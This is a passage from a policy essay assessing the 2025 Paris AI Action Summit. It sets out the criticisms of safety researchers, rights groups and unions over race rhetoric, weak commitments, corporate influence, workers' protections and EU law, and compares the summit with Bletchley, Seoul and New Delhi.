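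The defenders' argument still has some merit, because countries outside the EU did join and harm from a frontier model would spread beyond the countries that build them. It explains why France put access and languages into the statement, but not why the governments took biological weapons out, since new subjects can be added to a text without removing the old ones.

Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when this many countries draft a text together, they tend to look for the lowest common denominator and end up with a very weak statement.

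Bouverot later offered a different defence that relied less on the statement. She thinks universal agreement is unrealistic among so many countries. According to The American Bazaar, she prefers "coalitions of the willing", voluntary groups that can start work without waiting for everyone, and wants to agree on how to measure AI systems before setting rigid rules.

This is a sensible way to run a summit, and it fairly explains Paris's successes: Current AI for public-interest AI, the Coalition for Sustainable AI for the environment, and ROOST for online safety. But the method would have worked for severe risks too. France belonged to a network of ten safety institutes that were already planning joint tests. Its members could have launched a project in Paris to define and measure dangerous capabilities without anyone else having to sign, but the organisers chose not to use the method for this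 purpose.

### Investment and the race

The critics also objected to the money. According to CSIS, many campaigners who had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were dismayed by how much the French summit promoted the AI race. They feared that governments would encourage one another to build AI faster and with fewer checks.

A race can make everyone less safe even if nobody wants that. Suppose companies in two countries are each close to building a very powerful model and could spend six more months testing it. Both governments would prefer that both companies run the tests. But if one government fears that the other country's company will skip them and take the lead, it has a reason to let its own company skip them first. A public promise to go faster strengthens that fear. Transformer reported that experts in Paris kept describing the situation as a "collective action" problem, which countries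 could solve only through international agreements.

Macron's speech at the Grand Palais gave the critics much to object to. He told investors that France was "back in the race", promised to go "faster and faster", and finished with "Let's rush". OpenAI executives told Axios that, in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting huge data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety.

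Even so, the French money probably did little to speed up the race. Spread evenly to 2030, the pledges come each year to about 5 per cent of what five large technology companies invested in 2025. Those companies would hardly have slowed down if France had announced nothing. Some of the French data centres will also run existing models for ordinary customers, which does not help develop more dangerous ones.

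The political effect may have been larger. If the hosts of a summit created to manage AI's dangers talk mainly about catching up, other governments will find it easier to do the same. Starting on the summit's last day, the Commission dropped or delayed some of its AI rules, but not the AI Act's duties on severe risks, so the critics' fears only partly came true.

Company leaders replied that the greater danger was moving too slowly. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said "The biggest risk could be missing out", and added that every generation worries about new technology and is almost always wrong. Arthur Mensch of Mistral wanted Europeans to "adopt the technology faster". A month later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios (2025), "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity."

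If hospitals and factories elsewhere use AI well and European ones do not, Europe will become poorer and more dependent on foreign suppliers. Much of the growth that Aghion and Bouverot's commission hoped for would come from using AI rather than building it.

This argument doesn't address the safety researchers' concern, though, because adopting AI is different from developing it. A hospital that starts using an existing model to read scans is adopting AI, while a company that trains a much more powerful model is developing it. Europe could adopt today's models quickly while governments insisted on careful tests of the next ones, and neither Russell nor Bengio was asking hospitals to wait. A country that adopts AI too slowly loses income, and some patients may miss out on better care, but it can catch up later. Developing powerful systems too quickly could lead people to lose control of them,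 and they may not be able to recover from that.

Macron himself made the critics' case when he warned the leaders that if people lost trust in AI, parts of the economy would refuse to adopt it, and within a few years many citizens would say, "We do not want this". Russell had said more bluntly, "You cannot have innovation without safety". On this view, a government that wants fast adoption should also want convincing safety tests.

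Lehane's interview also shows how far OpenAI had moved on regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Congress for independent audits and an agency to license AI. By March 2025 the company wanted the federal government to override the states' AI laws. It proposed voluntary testing by a redesigned American safety institute, in return for protection from liability under those laws. Lehane said the reason was that companies like his had become "pretty comfortable" with releasing AI responsibly.

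OpenAI had a commercial interest in this position. Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI pivots to provider of 'democratic AI' in face of 'autocratic AI'*, reports that OpenAI staff promoted "democratic AI" to governments as an alternative to "autocratic AI" at a briefing during the summit, and that the company hoped to sell them more services. Anthropic had interests too, because legal duties modelled on its own safety policy would burden it less than its rivals, and limits on Chinese competitors would help it. Governments should check both companies' arguments against other evidence, though these interests don't make either argument wrong.

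Martin Tisné, the envoy for public-interest AI, had a better answer to the complaint about racing. He thought open models could stop a few firms from controlling AI. Concentrated power is a danger in its own right, and anyone who fears a reckless race should also worry about how much power the winner would have over everyone else.

However, Tisné's remedy may make the other danger worse. Five companies can agree on a safety test more easily than 500 can, and nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. These problems hardly matter for small models that translate Swahili or read medical scans. But for the most capable models, governments have to choose between spreading control widely and keeping the ability to stop a dangerous system. The Paris organisers avoided the choice by concentrating on small models. Amodei took the opposite side from Tisné when he argued that democracies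 should keep the lead, which would leave a few American companies with enormous power.

### Amodei's forecast in late 2026

Soon after the summit, Amodei told the podcast Hard Fork that people would look back on it in 2026 and 2027. He said he did not want to look like a fool and thought that "some people are going to look like fools" (quoted in Reece, 2025).

Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" is hard to score because he gave no test for it. To fit the description, AI would have to solve problems that the best human experts cannot, and carry out long pieces of ordinary work without someone checking every step.

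An AI system could make discoveries in a few subjects and still be an unreliable research assistant. A scientist interested in discoveries might then say that the country had arrived, while an employer who needed a reliable assistant would say it had not.

AI systems were far more capable by the end of 2026 than they had been during the summit, so Amodei's forecast was at least right about the direction. He had written "possibly", and his earlier window ran until the end of 2027, with an outer limit at the end of 2030. He was much closer than anyone who had treated such systems as science fiction. The speed of progress supports his argument that Paris was a bad time to set the subject aside.

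It is harder to judge whether the dangers have grown as fast, but Anthropic was still worried about them. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a pause three years earlier, issued a statement on Anthropic's warning about AI that improves itself. According to the statement's headline, Anthropic was considering a pause.

AI that helps build better AI could speed up progress and leave governments that meet once a year even less time to prepare. Anthropic's warning is not independent support for its chief executive's forecast, but the company had little commercial reason to consider a pause, which would cost it money.

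The forecast supports only part of the critics' case. Faster progress also makes jobs, energy and the protection of children more urgent, and all three were on the Paris agenda. The effect on work was one of Amodei's own three subjects, and the Paris governments had at least promised a network of observatories for it.

### New Delhi and Evian

Amodei and Tegmark had both put their hopes in the next summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The table compares that summit's declaration with the earlier texts and counts only countries.

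| Text | Countries | United States | China | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | Names them, and gives developers of powerful models a special responsibility |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 | Signed | Did not sign | Plans thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | Did not sign | Signed | Names only risks to information integrity |
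| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 86 | Signed | Signed | No concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Dawn |

The defenders of a wider agenda were right about signatures. Twenty-eight more countries signed in New Delhi than in Paris, and the United States signed again. A summit with a broad agenda can keep the United States on board, although the hosts may have to write a very general text to do so.

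The critics were right to worry about safety commitments. Tegmark had wanted the next summit to "embolden decisive action", and Amodei had wanted his three subjects at the top of the agenda. The organisers in New Delhi instead chose "impact" as the theme. Including more countries had not led governments to return to the thresholds they had planned in Seoul.

As in Paris, the most serious discussion of risk took place outside the main text. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records a panel whose speakers discussed slowing the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also wanted companies to be more open, and governments to build permanent institutions and systems for reporting incidents. These proposals were more specific than anything in the Paris statement, but a panel cannot commit a government to them.

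Macron came to New Delhi with much the same priorities as a year before. In Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*, he praises India's engineers, announces joint projects on health and translation, and presents a French plan to ban social networks for children under 15. He also argues that the future of AI belongs to those who combine innovation with responsibility. The plan for children was firmer than most measures from Paris and supports the defenders' claim that they took present harms seriously, but it did not address the risks from frontier models.

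France had another chance in June 2026, when it hosted the G7 at Evian. The G7 was a better place than the Paris summit to seek a stronger commitment, although it has only seven member countries, plus the EU, so it could never win more signatures. The United States and Britain are both members, China is not, and a small group can negotiate details that 86 countries would have no hope of agreeing on.

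Money was again prominent at the G7 summit in Evian. Bloomberg wrote that month that Macron's G7 legacy depended on AI funding and data centres, and SoftBank had just announced plans for French data centres. This suggests that French priorities had changed little since the Paris summit, but it does not show what the leaders agreed on safety, so Evian is weak evidence for either side.

Amodei wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, and lawmakers did more towards this than the summits did. California's law on safety frameworks and the AI Act's duties for the most capable models both partly meet his request. Neither law depended on a summit declaration, but both build on ideas that companies and governments had worked out around Bletchley and Seoul, when they still had a summit deadline to meet.

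## Criticism over rights, corporate power and accountability

Human rights groups, trade unions and academics also called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, though many of them were glad it had dropped the Bletchley agenda. They cared most about AI already in use, such as programs that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment, and they wanted enforceable rules.

John Tasioulas, Ignacio Cofone and Caroline Green, writing for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the shift away from existential threats but blamed the leading democracies for failing to agree on how to regulate AI. They also found arguments for regulation in Vance's speech. He had warned that large companies ask for safety rules that keep smaller rivals out, and had promised AI that would raise wages instead of replacing workers. The scholars replied that fair markets need strong competition enforcement and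 that pro-worker AI needs strong unions, and they doubted that the Trump administration would support either.

Democracies probably could not agree on a common approach while Washington objected to multilateral language even in a non-binding text. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposed a more practical approach in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, with like-minded countries finding other forums and building shared standards for testing AI, as they have for aircraft and medicines.

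Müller and Spielkamp direct AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they welcomed Current AI and were pleased that AI's environmental impact had reached international politics. But they thought the hosts had applauded the large technology companies and adopted the companies' belief that bigger models are better. They wanted smaller systems for specific problems. The Paris Charter's endorsers wanted those too, so the disagreement was largely about where most of the money was going.

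### Promises without enforcement

The digital rights group Access Now thought the Paris statement had the right intentions but was "devoid of tangible action". It also argued in *AI Action Summit* (2025) that governments had fallen below a standard they had already accepted. In resolutions over the previous 18 months, the UN General Assembly had applied human rights law to the whole life of an AI system and rejected systems that cannot comply with it. The Paris statement omits this limit, and only ten countries endorsed the Paris Charter, which includes it.

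India was one of the ten. An automated system in the state of Telangana has excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing, according to Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026). The charter relies on existing national and international rules for accountability, so it gives those people no new remedy.

Bouverot preferred voluntary coalitions because they can start at once, and binding rules are slow. The European Commission published its white paper on AI in 2020, as CSIS notes, and the first provisions of the resulting AI Act took effect five years later. In her February 2026 speech in New Delhi, published in Digital Watch Observatory's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), Bouverot listed several results of the coalition method: Current AI's Suno Sutra device, the Resilient AI Challenge, and a working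 group on sustainable AI co-chaired by France and India.

Willing partners can make or organise all of these things, but this method does not restrain a company that would rather not take part. Several of the biggest builders of data centres stayed out of the Coalition for Sustainable AI. AlgorithmWatch also stayed out, but for the opposite reason. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch called the coalition window-dressing because its founding document contains no enforceable obligations, and AlgorithmWatch joined more than 100 civil society groups in a separate campaign.

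The AI Now Institute argued more broadly, in an essay published a month before the New Delhi summit, that voluntary promises can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. The risk is real, but the Seoul commitments at least gave California's lawmakers something to build on. A voluntary promise can become the basis for a law if it is specific enough to copy, but few of the Paris promises were that specific.

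### Rights in Macron's European model

In his speech to investors on 10 February, Macron described what made the European approach to AI distinctive. He promised to defend copyright, preserve human creativity and protect children and teenagers. CSIS pointed out that he had left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been central to the EU's own approach since 2020.

The omission is telling, but Macron had left regulation for the leaders' session on 11 February. There he called for individual privacy and a framework against mass control, Anadolu Agency reported. He also answered Vance directly, saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to Oman Observer's *AI development ‘needs rules’, says Macron*.

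The statement also refers to human rights, though ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025) calls the language "weak and generic". ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, also thought the summit's programme concentrated on how companies use AI and neglected how states use it in welfare, migration and policing, where a mistake can deprive someone of income or freedom. Governments hosted the summit and made up most of the signatories, so they had a reason to prefer discussing companies' use of AI.

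### "Public interest" and market power

In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, the two directors supported France's plan for public-interest AI but expected it to fail unless governments also dealt with a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". Uyi Stewart of Data.org made a similar point about African language data.

Abeba Birhane, who founded a research laboratory on AI accountability in Ireland, spoke on a summit panel about public-interest AI. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, she argues that most public-interest AI projects give the public more AI or give companies better data. Better data can make a model more accurate, but an accurate model may still be used for surveillance. She would rather fund independent audits, public registers of the AI systems that governments use, investigative journalism, unions and legal action.

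Birhane is right that accuracy does not make a use of AI legitimate, but she is too critical of data projects. An audit could have found the gap in the South African HIV chatbot's vocabulary, but only better language data could fill it. Current AI's first grants covered both datasets and audit tools, which seems a sensible response to her criticism.

Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital defended the summit. He told Computer Weekly that the government events that matter are those that lead to "institutions, money, change and delivery", and he thought Macron had got people talking about AI as a public asset. Marcus also liked the emphasis on public-interest AI, but warned that the phrase could become "public interest washing" unless its meaning was made clearer. Her colleague Andrew Strait thought the test would be who sat on Current AI's board, since its funders included companies.

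Neither Bracken's institutions nor Current AI's grants reduce anyone's market share, and the Paris statement's phrase about market concentration came with no action.

### Workers

Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union spoke on the main stage, alongside the heads of Airbus, the recruitment company Adecco and the International Labour Organization. She warned that even by modest forecasts, many millions of people would lose their jobs to AI within five years. She said governments could either let AI widen the gap between rich and poor or give workers a say in how employers use it. In UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025), she said workers did not trust their employers to include them in these decisions.

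Forecasts of new jobs only partly address her criticism. In 2020 the World Economic Forum predicted that automation could disrupt 85 million jobs by 2025 and create 97 million. Even if total employment rises, a dismissed call-centre worker in Lille may not get one of the new jobs. That depends on training, pay and location, which unions bargain over.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), whose member unions represent 45 million workers, wrote to Macron asking for laws on AI at work, more seats for unions at future summits and competition measures that could break up the largest technology companies (Davies, 2025, *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit*).

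The unions got the employers' pledge, whose text is stronger than its critics might expect. In the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), companies promise to consult unions, protect staff from misuse of digital surveillance, and require AI suppliers to respect labour standards for data workers, including living wages. This last promise meets one of the main demands of African Tech Workers Rising, a group of data workers and content moderators who came to the summit with UNI's support.

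Enforcement is much weaker. An international working group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025. Companies would then assess themselves, and the organisers could present the combined results at the 2026 G7 summit in France. Combined results would not show a union which company had broken its commitments, and a company that assesses itself can overlook the complaint that matters most to its staff.

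### Who had influence

Before the summit opened, Amnesty International (2025) called civil society's part in the main programme "wholly inadequate" and complained that the organisers had not helped activists who needed visas. Access Now said that France had invited few civil society groups to the official event, especially from poorer countries, and had given technology companies more prominence.

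The organisers could reply that about 50 civil society groups helped prepare the trust track alone. Several of the summit's sharpest critics also attended. Kak and Myers West were delegates, and Birhane praised the "diverse participation pool". Well-known critics could evidently get in, but it was probably much harder for someone who needed a visa and had no institution to pay for the trip.

A host can also argue that companies must be present if anyone is to influence them. The Seoul commitments and the employers' pledge support this, because neither could exist without companies. But companies also had a good deal of influence of their own in Paris. China Daily reported that many people at the summit pressed the EU to soften its rules, and EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said afterwards that she agreed with industry that there was "too much overlapping regulation".

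Kak had already complained of "complete industry capture" after the Bletchley summit, as quoted in AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. According to AI Now, the summits regularly reserve their second day for closed talks between governments and companies, with very few campaigners present. Excluding the companies would achieve little. The ETUC's request for more seats is more useful, provided they are in the closed meetings as well as on the public stage.

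### Does EU law fill the gap?

Europeans also answered the charge that Paris produced no binding rules by arguing that a summit statement did not need to repeat those already in the EU's AI Act. The Act carries penalties and applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU.

More than 100 organisations had already challenged this argument in a Le Monde article, also available as the European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025). They thought the Act too weak on surveillance and predictive policing. They also objected that it stops at the EU's borders, while European companies profit from exporting surveillance tools. The Act does nothing for the Kenyan workers they cited, who label violent text for less than two dollars an hour.

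Protection for workers is another gap. industriAll Europe reports that the ETUC has since asked for a separate EU law that would let workers challenge and overturn automated decisions. It says unions are already seeing automated dismissals and invasive monitoring.

The argument from EU law also depends on the EU keeping its rules, and the summit's hosts were among those who wanted to loosen them. Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit* reported that Brian Chen of the American non-profit Data & Society, speaking in Paris, feared that pressure from the United States and elsewhere would weaken the AI Act. The Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive the same week, and negotiators later agreed to delay the rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 Macron still listed simplification among his priorities for Europe, Science|Business reported.

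Sandra Wachter, who studies technology law at Oxford, told Computer Weekly that she often asks people to list the laws standing in the way of progress, and that in many areas there are none. Virkkunen's complaint about overlap partly answers her, because two laws can require similar paperwork for the same product. That would justify merging the forms, but it is a poor reason to drop the liability proposal.

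### How the two groups of critics compare

Safety researchers and rights groups shared many criticisms of the summit. Both found the statement vague, thought voluntary promises inadequate, and disliked the talk of an AI race. They also proposed some similar measures. Amodei asked governments to support outside evaluators, and Birhane asked for independent audits and public databases of AI incidents. ARTICLE 19 compared Paris unfavourably with Bletchley, whose declaration had at least warned of significant risks, and called for "AI safety, grounded in human rights".

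The summit's critics disagreed about which harms should come first. The organisations that wrote in Le Monde called existential risks "a distraction" from discrimination and exploitation that were already happening. AI Now complained that the Bletchley and Seoul agreements covered only a narrow set of future risks, but many safety researchers considered those agreements the best thing the summits had produced.

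The Paris summit offers some evidence against the argument that talk of catastrophic AI risk distracts governments from present harms. Governments almost completely stopped talking about catastrophe in Paris, yet they agreed no binding rules on surveillance, discrimination or working conditions. Investment and national competition took up much of the attention instead. The evidence is not clean, since Trump's return would have made binding rules difficult anyway. But catastrophic risk was again far from the centre of the New Delhi summit a year later, and Amnesty International still found the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection for rights.

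However, a focus on security can draw attention away from present harms. Computer Weekly reported that Britain's renamed AI Security Institute would no longer consider bias or freedom of expression. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which had also distrusted the Bletchley agenda, thought the idea of AI safety had always been easy to reduce to national security.

Neither group's remedies would address the harms that concern the other. A capability threshold for frontier models would not cover the Telangana welfare system, which is not advanced but can wrongly cut off a family's food support. A ban on discrimination would not stop an unbiased model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments need both kinds of rule, and outside inspectors with a legal right to examine AI systems could help enforce either.

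Views on open models are harder to reconcile. Linda Griffin of Mozilla told Computer Weekly that the first two summits had treated open source only as a risk, and she considered Paris a resounding success for changing that. She wanted open models to weaken the largest companies' hold on the market. Safety researchers who worry about very capable open models have reason to regret the shift in Paris.
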